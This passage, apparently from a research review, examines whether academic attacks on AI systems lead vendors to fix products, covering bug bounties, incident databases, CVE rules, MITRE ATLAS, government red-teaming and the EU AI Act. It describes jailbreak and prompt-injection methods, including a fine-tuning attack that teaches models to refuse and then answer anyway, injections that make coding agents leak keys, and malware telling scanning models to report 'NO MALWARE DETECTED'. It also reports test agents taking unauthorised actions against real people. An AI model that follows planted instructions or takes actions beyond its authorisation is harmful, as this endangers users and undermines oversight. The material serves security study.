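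The team, led from Stanford University, rewrote the answers to harmless questions. Each new answer first refused on safety grounds, then said that the discussion of the safety policy was over and answered the question anyway. OpenAI's filter flagged 10.2% of these examples, barely more than the 9.8% it flagged in the original data. A model trained on them learns to refuse and then answer anyway.

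Kazdan and colleagues explain the difference from earlier attacks with a formula. If *R* means that the model begins by refusing a harmful request, then:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful answer | *R*) × P(*R*) + P(harmful answer | not *R*) × P(not *R*)

Most earlier attacks of this kind reduced P(*R*), the probability of a refusal. On the open model Llama 3 8B, one of them reduced it from 91% to 13%. The new attack left it at 86% but raised the chance of a harmful answer after a refusal from 4% to 65%. A defence that forces the model to start with a refusal stops the older attacks but has almost no effect on the new one.

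Training GPT-4o on 1,000 examples cost about $85 and raised its rate of harmful answers to the test requests from 8.6% to 57%. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the rate rose from 1.3% to 72%.

Kazdan and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack on 17 January 2025 and submitted a formal report on 23 January. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and awarded a bounty on 21 February. Its fine-tuning team read the work before publication and gave permission to publish, as did Anthropic. The researchers don't mention a fix by either company or a later attempt to repeat the attack, so this report rates both companies' responses as "acknowledged only".

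OpenAI's payment is surprising because its bounty had excluded the content of model responses since 2023. The company may have treated the attack as a flaw in its fine-tuning service rather than a jailbreak of the model. If so, researchers can sometimes earn a bounty for an attack on a model by showing that it defeats a particular safeguard.

### Paid quietly or declined

Companies can also pay a bounty without warning the public. In 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described prompt injections against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. Instructions in a comment or the title of a proposed code change could make an agent leak passwords and access keys. All three companies paid bounties, ranging from $100 to $1,337, but none published an advisory or requested a CVE. Customers still using an older version of an agent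 therefore had no official notice that it was unsafe.

Companies also reject reports that researchers consider serious. In September 2025 the security firm FireTail told Google that invisible characters in an email or calendar invitation could carry instructions to Gemini. Google took no action and classified the problem as social engineering, a trick played on a person. That reasoning is weak because the assistant reads the hidden text, which the person can't see.

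Companies reject some reports under published rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that accepts all its edits automatically, and other software may then run the edited files. Anthropic doesn't count this as a flaw, since the user chose the mode. The rule is reasonable for programmers who understand the risk, but it puts the burden on users, as does Tesla's advice to keep watching the road.

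### Who takes part, and does payment predict repair?

Academics, including Kazdan and Kulynych, have used these programmes. A Microsoft executive quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2026) said that participants in the company's 2026 event ranged from high school students to college professors. But the companies don't say how much of the money goes to universities. Invitation-only events and higher bounties for conventional flaws favour professional hunters, one of whom earned $811,000 from Google in 2025.

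Freedom to publish probably matters more to academics than the size of the reward. Google asks for reasonable notice but says "we buy bugs, not silence", which suits researchers who plan to publish anyway. In 2024 it also planned grants for studying jailbreaks and other problems its bounties exclude. Grants suit university teams better than bounties because they pay for the work even if it finds no qualifying flaw.

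AI tools have made it harder for people who submit careful bug reports to get attention. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The freeze didn't cover Google's AI programme, but companies may respond to the same pressure on their AI bounties by holding more invitation-only events.

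None of the four companies publishes the share of paid AI reports that led to a fix. Google's figure of one in six covers all reports, including invalid ones, so the rate for paid reports is probably much higher. The rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot come closest to tying payment to a fix, because they generally exclude flaws that Microsoft handles by changing only the documentation. The fine-tuning case shows that OpenAI has no such rule, or doesn't always apply it.

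## Do incident databases and vulnerability records reach the people who build products?

Security firms, banks, compliance staff and researchers use these records, but no vendor seems to have said that a record led it to change a product. Unlike a private report, a public record can warn every company with a similar product, but many records appear after the vendor has acted. Databases of AI harm also leave out most academic attacks because those attacks hurt nobody. Some flaws in AI assistants now get CVE numbers, but the CVE system suits ordinary software better than models.

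### Incidents, flaws and techniques

An incident record describes harm that has happened, such as money lost to a scam. A vulnerability record describes a flaw in a particular product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A technique record describes a method of attack that may work on many products, such as hiding instructions in a web page.

The 2019 Cylance bypass appears in all three kinds of collection. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the account by Skylight Cyber, which found the bypass. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques run by the US non-profit MITRE, and AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, both include it as a case study. CERT published a vulnerability note about it.

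| Collection | What it records | Where entries come from | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | harm and near harm | published sources that anyone can submit | its editors |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | harm and possible harm | news articles | mostly software |
| AVID | flaws in AI systems | outside reports and other collections, including ATLAS | its editors |
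| MITRE ATLAS | techniques, with case studies | security firms, other companies and researchers | MITRE |
| CVE | flaws in particular products | reports from anyone | an authorised organisation, often the vendor |

CVE records are the easiest for an engineer to act on because they must name an affected product and should name the repaired version. The Cylance entry from AVID (2023) classifies the attack as an adversarial example and links to accounts of it, but doesn't record whether Cylance fixed the flaw. The entry came out almost four years after the attack.

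### Attacks in the AI Incident Database

Before turning to phishing pages, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for harm caused by adversarial examples. They found no such incident, and none in which an attacker had computed gradients.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of that search. The database had grown to more than 750 incidents by September 2024 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). But most of the deliberate harm it records comes from people using AI as a tool rather than attacking AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, puts 329 of 426 incidents of malicious use under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems involved.

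The database's rules also keep most research out. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors accept an incident only if the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. They file a paper on a theoretical attack as an "issue", meaning a harm that has yet to occur, and normally exclude security demonstrations that hurt nobody. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so the database would usually not record an attack that a vendor's own filter stopped.

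These rules are sensible for a record of harm. Under them, the lack of adversarial examples in the database suggests that the attacks have rarely caused harm that anyone noticed and reported, but it is weak evidence of whether they work.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI incident monitor in 2023. The monitor searches the world's news for incidents and groups articles about the same event. This gives it wide coverage, but an attack that no news outlet reports is unlikely to appear.

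Other sources do record real attacks on models. MITRE (2023) describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system, which led to losses of over $77 million. The attackers animated photographs of real people and replaced the phone's camera feed with the video. This was an evasion attack, but it didn't need the calculated changes that most research papers study.

### Exercises in MITRE ATLAS

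MITRE labels each ATLAS case study an "incident" if a real attacker was responsible or an "exercise" if researchers were. Of 13 consecutive case studies added between December 2025 and March 2026, eight are exercises and five are incidents (MITRE ATLAS, 2026).

Only one of the five incidents involved an attempt to fool a model with a doctored input. A piece of malware contained an instruction for any language model examining it to report "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that this didn't work on the models they tried. In another incident, somebody slipped instructions to delete users' files into Amazon's coding assistant, but an error in the code kept the instructions from running. The other three were a fake email connector that copied users' messages to its maker, malware that used a language model to generate its commands, and malware that used an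 OpenAI service to secretly receive an attacker's commands and send back the results.

People who don't check the labels on ATLAS case studies can easily overestimate the danger. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, says ATLAS has 57 "real-world" case studies. All 57 involve attacks on real products, but criminals did not carry out all of them.

MITRE has made the difference clearer. In September 2025 it began giving each technique one of three levels of maturity, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as follows:

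- Feasible: researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

MITRE rates one of the techniques, searching published research for ways to attack a model, at only the middle level, "Demonstrated", so it had apparently recorded no criminal using it. That fits the claim that real attackers guess, although criminals who read papers would leave little evidence of it.

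The exercises do bring academic findings to practitioners. Researchers at two Chinese universities and one Australian university found 20 flaws in 11 software frameworks for building language-model applications. The flaws let an attacker run code on the machine hosting the application, in some cases through prompt injection. MITRE dates the work to February 2025 but added it to ATLAS in March 2026, too late to prompt a quick repair. MITRE was much faster in February 2026, when it added four demonstrated attacks on the personal assistant OpenClaw, each within two weeks of the demonstration. It now updates ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

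### Why CVE numbers fit models poorly

CERT's note on Cylance lists no CVE number and describes the flaw as one case of a common weakness in machine learning. The note also went out of date quickly. It quotes Cylance as saying it had "fully remediated" the flaw, and CERT last revised it on 1 August 2019. Five weeks later, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition.

The organisations that assign CVE numbers now follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). For a commercial product, that organisation is often the vendor, which gets the first chance to decide whether to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body has to make its own decision. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a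 dispute.

The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.0* (2024), which took effect that August, bars an organisation from basing its decision to assign a CVE number solely on whether the product uses AI. In doubtful cases, the organisation should assign one.

Other rules still exclude much of adversarial machine learning. Under these rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. Spam filters, malware detectors and prompt injection filters are all imperfect, so most evasion attacks on them wouldn't qualify. The rules make exceptions for a method that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific flaw in how a vendor built it. Skylight's bypass exploited special treatment of one video game, so it might have qualified under the second exception if the current rules had existed in 2019.

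The rule is reasonable for ordinary antivirus software. Every day criminals produce malware that gets past some detector, and giving each sample a CVE number would make the list useless. The rule works less well when one trick gets most malware past a product, because customers then need to know about the systematic weakness.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the argument further, proposing CVE numbers for the software that runs a model and the applications built on it, but not for the model itself. NVIDIA argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. It has an interest in this position because it releases its own models, though it also makes the kind of software that would still get numbers.

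Recent practice partly follows this division. CVE-2025-8217 covers the sabotaged Amazon assistant, whose code an attacker changed by misusing an access token. CVE-2026-25253 covers a flaw in OpenClaw that let a malicious link steal a login token and take over the user's computer. Both are conventional software flaws in AI products. CVE-2026-24301, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft took eight months to fix, is closer to an attack on a model, but it has a definite vendor and product. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to separate attacks on models from flaws in the surrounding software and supply chain, which suggests the distinction is not easy to see in the records.

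### A warning about all neural networks

In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, also called CERT/CC, tried recording the weakness of the whole method instead of one product. Its note VU#425163 concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ step by step to reduce its average error on examples. The note describes what an attacker can then do. For an input *x* that the network *f* labels *y*, the attacker can find another input *x*′ such that:

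|*x* − *x*′| < ε, but *f*(θ, *x*′) = *y*′, a different label

Here ε is the largest change the attacker allows. The claim is too strong if it means that any ε is enough, because a network's scores change gradually with its input and a small enough change usually doesn't alter the label. But the change an attacker needs is often too small for a person to notice. The weakness also isn't limited to models trained by gradient descent. Lowd and Meek had fooled a naive Bayes filter, which learns by counting words.

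This note cites a paper that had appeared only that February, in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences. Like them, CERT warned that processing inputs beforehand or hiding the model's gradients fails against an attacker who knows about the defence. It recommended training on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and protecting the model with other software.

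The note didn't give any company a specific task. It described no particular product, so CERT didn't notify any vendors. CERT also knew of no specific practical solution. Today's rules wouldn't allow a CVE record for the note, because they require at least one named product. Companies could still have used the advice, but the note wouldn't show whether any did.

### Repairs without a record

When a vendor fixes a chatbot on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the vendor has less reason to publish a record. Under the CVE rules, a flaw should get a number if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act. For a hosted service, whether a flaw gets a number usually depends on how harmful the vendor thinks it is.

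Microsoft said in 2024 that it would publish CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to do anything. Other repairs get much less publicity. OpenAI customers discussed the changes to logit bias on a developer forum after their programs began to behave differently. The makers of the coding agents that Guan and colleagues attacked did not request a CVE, although customers with old versions needed to act.

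Missing records make it harder for competitors to check their own products. They also cause CVE counts to understate how many attacks vendors have fixed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik said in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. Cerkovnik leads vulnerability coordination at CISA, the US agency that pays for the programme. More records would help only if somebody had time to handle them. At a forum in July, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that AI tools were finding so many flaws that the work of checking, fixing and numbering them had grown.

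### Duties to report incidents

Several laws now require companies to report incidents to a government:

- The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.
- California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days.
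- The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026. The first warning is due within 24 hours.

In 2021 the US road-safety regulator also began requiring carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

A university demonstration would not normally trigger any of these duties, because when researchers fool their own car or take over their own chatbot account, nobody has suffered serious harm and no criminal has exploited the flaw. The reports go to authorities rather than other developers, and California plans to publish only anonymised summaries. Regulators could learn from the reports which attacks criminals have started to use, but the demand for a fix would then come from the incident rather than the original paper.

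### Who uses the records?

The best evidence of use by industry comes from ATLAS. Sixteen companies helped with its latest expansion, including Microsoft, Siemens, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. The project produced scripts for testing a company's chatbot with prompt injection, and running them is more likely to reveal a flaw than reading a description. ThreatQ, a commercial tool for tracking security threats, imports ATLAS techniques and case studies automatically. Security teams can therefore get the records, but these sources contain no example of a product that changed as a result.

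The AI Incident Database mainly attracts people who don't build products. It has sought funding from firms that help companies manage risk and comply with rules, and its staff have published a case study on using its data for such work. The AI Index, an annual report on the field, takes its yearly incident counts from the database, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes them. A compliance officer might use an incident to persuade a company to test a product or not to buy it, but neither decision would show up as a vendor's fix.

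The database's editors also record responses, which are concrete actions someone took because of an incident, such as correcting a system. These entries could help a researcher count product changes, but they would show the effect of the incident rather than of the database. Similarly, a CVE number issued with a patch doesn't show that the number caused the patch.

No published study seems to have tracked what other vendors do after a record appears, which would be needed to show whether the record causes change. When Cylance, Google and Amazon explained their fixes, they credited the researchers' work or disclosures, not a database entry.

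## Has research changed products through hiring, testing and regulation?

The evidence is clearest for testing. In 2025 OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent that US government testers had found, and it strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse during months of British testing. Hiring has probably changed products too, but the work happens inside companies, so there is little public evidence of it. Regulators have so far mostly adopted the researchers' terms, because the EU's rule on attacks against AI systems is not binding before December 2027.

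### Researchers who joined vendors

Nicholas Carlini attacked Google's voice assistant in 2016 as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He later worked at Google DeepMind, where he led the 2024 extraction paper, and has since moved to Anthropic. Hyrum Anderson, who helped write *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and the NIST taxonomy of attacks, has moved between security firms and Microsoft and now works at Cisco.

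Adversarial machine learning researchers hired by companies may make changes that don't look like adversarial machine learning. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, described lessons from attacking Microsoft's own machine-learning systems. The most important protections were still ordinary ones, such as access control and permissions, and academic tools often didn't meet business needs. An expert in adversarial examples might therefore improve a product by restricting who can query the model, a change that nobody outside the company would connect with a paper.

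An employee can also get a flaw fixed without a formal report, a publication date or a public retest. We know about the Gmail repair only because Google's researchers wrote about it, so the public record probably understates the effect of hiring. But that effect is also easy to overstate, because a company that recruits people to attack its models must already be worried about attacks. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers moved to companies or recorded what they changed there.

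### Did inside access get attacks fixed?

The 2024 extraction paper is the best test of whether hiring researchers changes products, because employees of OpenAI and Google, the two companies whose services were attacked, helped write it. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to extract the weights and helped confirm that the method worked. They also proposed defences, and they describe the changes OpenAI and Google made as similar to those proposals. An outside team might have had its accounts suspended before it finished.

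That access made the result more certain, but it doesn't explain the fix very well. Several of the same people worked on the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, which OpenAI addressed with a filter that missed two-token phrases. One of them, A. Feder Cooper, also worked on the extraction of whole books, which some of the vendors' models still allowed when the 90 days ran out. The vendors knew these researchers well in each case, but some flaws were easier to fix than others.

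Outside researchers have also prompted quick fixes. Townsend reported in SecurityWeek that the security firm Zenity told OpenAI on 4 June 2026 about AgentForger, an attack that planted a hidden agent and sent it instructions by email. OpenAI accepted the findings within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June. University teams at Ben-Gurion and Stanford also got several vendors to make changes.

Access to an insider probably matters more when a flaw's importance is hard to see, because the insider can explain it to the right engineer. Without that access, a jailbreak report may get only an automated reply. But papers written jointly with company staff are a biased sample, since a company is unlikely to lend staff to a project whose results it doesn't want published.

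### From red teams to system cards

A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. Software companies had used red teams for years before Microsoft's red team began attacking machine-learning models. The practice became much more visible with language models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. More than 50 outside experts took part in the testing.

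Some of these tests measure whether a model knows anything dangerous, while others measure whether an attacker can get past its safeguards. Sixteen outside experts with relevant doctorates tried to extract dangerous biological information from ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. According to VentureBeat, they found that the agent could combine published work on creating and modifying biological threats. OpenAI then rated the agent's capability in this area "High" as a precaution and added classifiers that scan all of its traffic.

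In tests, one classifier caught 96% of the biology-related content, and a second caught 84% of the content about weapons. If the second checks only what the first has flagged, and their errors are independent, the pair would catch about 81% of weapons content. These percentages are for a fixed set of test material, and an attacker who keeps rewording a request could evade the classifiers more often.

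The experts' findings are good evidence of why OpenAI added the classifiers, but the experts mainly tested the agent's knowledge. Google's tests of Gemini before and after training it on attacks are closer to academic research. When a vendor publishes figures from before and after a change and names the attacks that prompted it, other explanations are much less plausible than when the vendor publishes only a score.

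### Government tests of OpenAI's products

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies: CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Both took part under voluntary agreements with the company.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Products | ChatGPT Agent | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 |
| Period | July 2025 | from May to August 2025 |
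| What it tested | whether an attacker could take over an agent's session | whether universal jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards against biological misuse |
| What it found | two new flaws, with an attack that worked about half the time | more than a dozen flaws |
| OpenAI's response | a fix within one business day | changes to the product, its enforcement of the rules and its classifiers |

CAISI's team at first thought its two flaws were useless to attackers, because other protections in the product stood in the way. Both were conventional software flaws. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and got past those protections. An attacker could have controlled the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. (The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.)

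Prompt injection therefore turned two apparently harmless flaws into an urgent problem. CAISI found the flaws, but university researchers deserve some of the credit because they had been publishing such attacks since 2023. The evidence linking the report to the repair is strong, because OpenAI itself describes both. The repair probably came after release, since CAISI red-teamed the released version, although it had early access to the agent. OpenAI doesn't explain what it changed or report testing the repair against variants of the attack, so the grade is "narrow fix".

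AISI's work is better evidence of changes before release. Its testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again, with meetings about once a week. One group of flaws let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to stop this. It also used the testers' universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. But the work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI does not date individual fixes, so some may have come after release.

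The testers had far more help than a criminal would. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, use versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and switch off individual defences. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages make sense in a test meant to find weaknesses quickly, though critics of academic attacks object when research assumes similar advantages.

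According to OpenAI, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned. That supports calling this a "class-level fix" for universal jailbreaks on this subject, though the evidence is OpenAI's summary of the testers' opinion.

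No government institute seems to have published a comparable case in 2026. AISI reported that in a British test of agents' hacking skill that summer, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The case isn't comparable because the failure occurred in a test and was not a product flaw that a vendor then fixed.

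### A shared vocabulary

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, shows how research terms reach official documents. Its writers, who came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK institutes, deliberately kept the terminology consistent with the research literature. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each kind of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, so that other standards can refer to it.

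NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. It describes defences and their limits but doesn't recommend how much risk a company should accept, so a vendor can't pass or fail it. A vendor whose security policy uses the word "evasion" may have read the taxonomy without making its product any harder to fool. NIST planned to update the document every year, but the March 2025 edition was still the latest on its website in December 2026.

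### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act uses some of these terms in a legal requirement. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change how the systems work by exploiting their weaknesses. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the measures must, "where appropriate", cover data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and the poisoning of ready-made components that developers train further.

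High-risk systems include many used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Spam filters, smart speakers and ordinary chatbots don't normally qualify, and the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle rules. So Article 15 would not have forced Tesla to repair its cameras or Amazon to repair the Echo.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the dates that summer. The law firm Cooley notes that the change took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The timetable is now:

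| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models already require developers of the most capable ones to carry out and document adversarial testing. For chatbots, that duty matters more than Article 15. But the large developers were publishing such tests before the rules took effect in August 2025, so the law probably didn't prompt them to start.

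One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. That standard covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft, with publication planned for January 2027.

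After a standard is published, the European Commission must review it and list it in the EU's official journal before a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law (the Commission's *General FAQ*). To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if members approved the draft, and that comments would be held over for the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). A researcher who spots a weak test in a draft might therefore have to wait for the second edition to see it fixed.

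The contents of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) suggest what a vendor would have to show:

- which attacks and weaknesses are relevant to the system and the setting where it runs
- what the vendor does to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack
- how it tested the system, what it assumed the attacker knew, and what counted as a pass
- why it used another measure, if a technique in the standard wasn't reasonably attainable

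The third item reflects a lesson from the research. The attack on Gmail's file-type model showed that success can depend heavily on access to the model's parameters, so a test result means little unless the vendor states how much the attacker knew.

The draft also states that no one can eliminate every risk, so a vendor could document a weakness, justify accepting it and still comply. This is sensible, given how many published defences have failed, but complete documentation therefore won't prove that a product resists attack. For now, Article 15 is good evidence that research influenced legislators but very weak evidence that it changed products. Some companies may be preparing early, but a change made in 2026 could just as easily have another cause.

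### Would companies have tested anyway?

Companies had commercial reasons to start testing. A business won't connect an agent to its email if strangers can take over the agent, and a widely shared jailbreak embarrasses the vendor. Politicians were also pressing companies to test. In July 2023, seven AI developers promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. Any of these pressures could have led companies to set up red teams without academic research.

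Before ChatGPT, commercial interest doesn't seem to have been enough to make organisations secure their models, since few of those interviewed in 2020 did so. Publishing papers hadn't been enough either, as by 2021 Anderson had counted more than 2,300 on the subject in six years. Cisco, which sells security products, reports that the World Economic Forum found in 2025 that only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. But these surveys covered many kinds of organisations, so they are weak evidence about the few companies that build the largest models.

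Commercial pressure gives a company a reason to test its models, but not the knowledge of how to test well. Google's tests of Gemini showed that attacks designed for an old model can make a new one look safer than it is. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had made a similar point about published defences. A company that didn't know this could have run old attacks, got a reassuring result and released the product.

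The flaws in ChatGPT Agent support the same conclusion. OpenAI had its own security staff and a strong commercial reason to find them, but the danger became clear only when CAISI combined ordinary hacking with prompt injection. A security firm might have found the same combination later, as Zenity did with AgentForger, or a criminal might have found it first. Research probably didn't create the demand for testing, but it made the tests harder to pass and may have exposed some flaws sooner.
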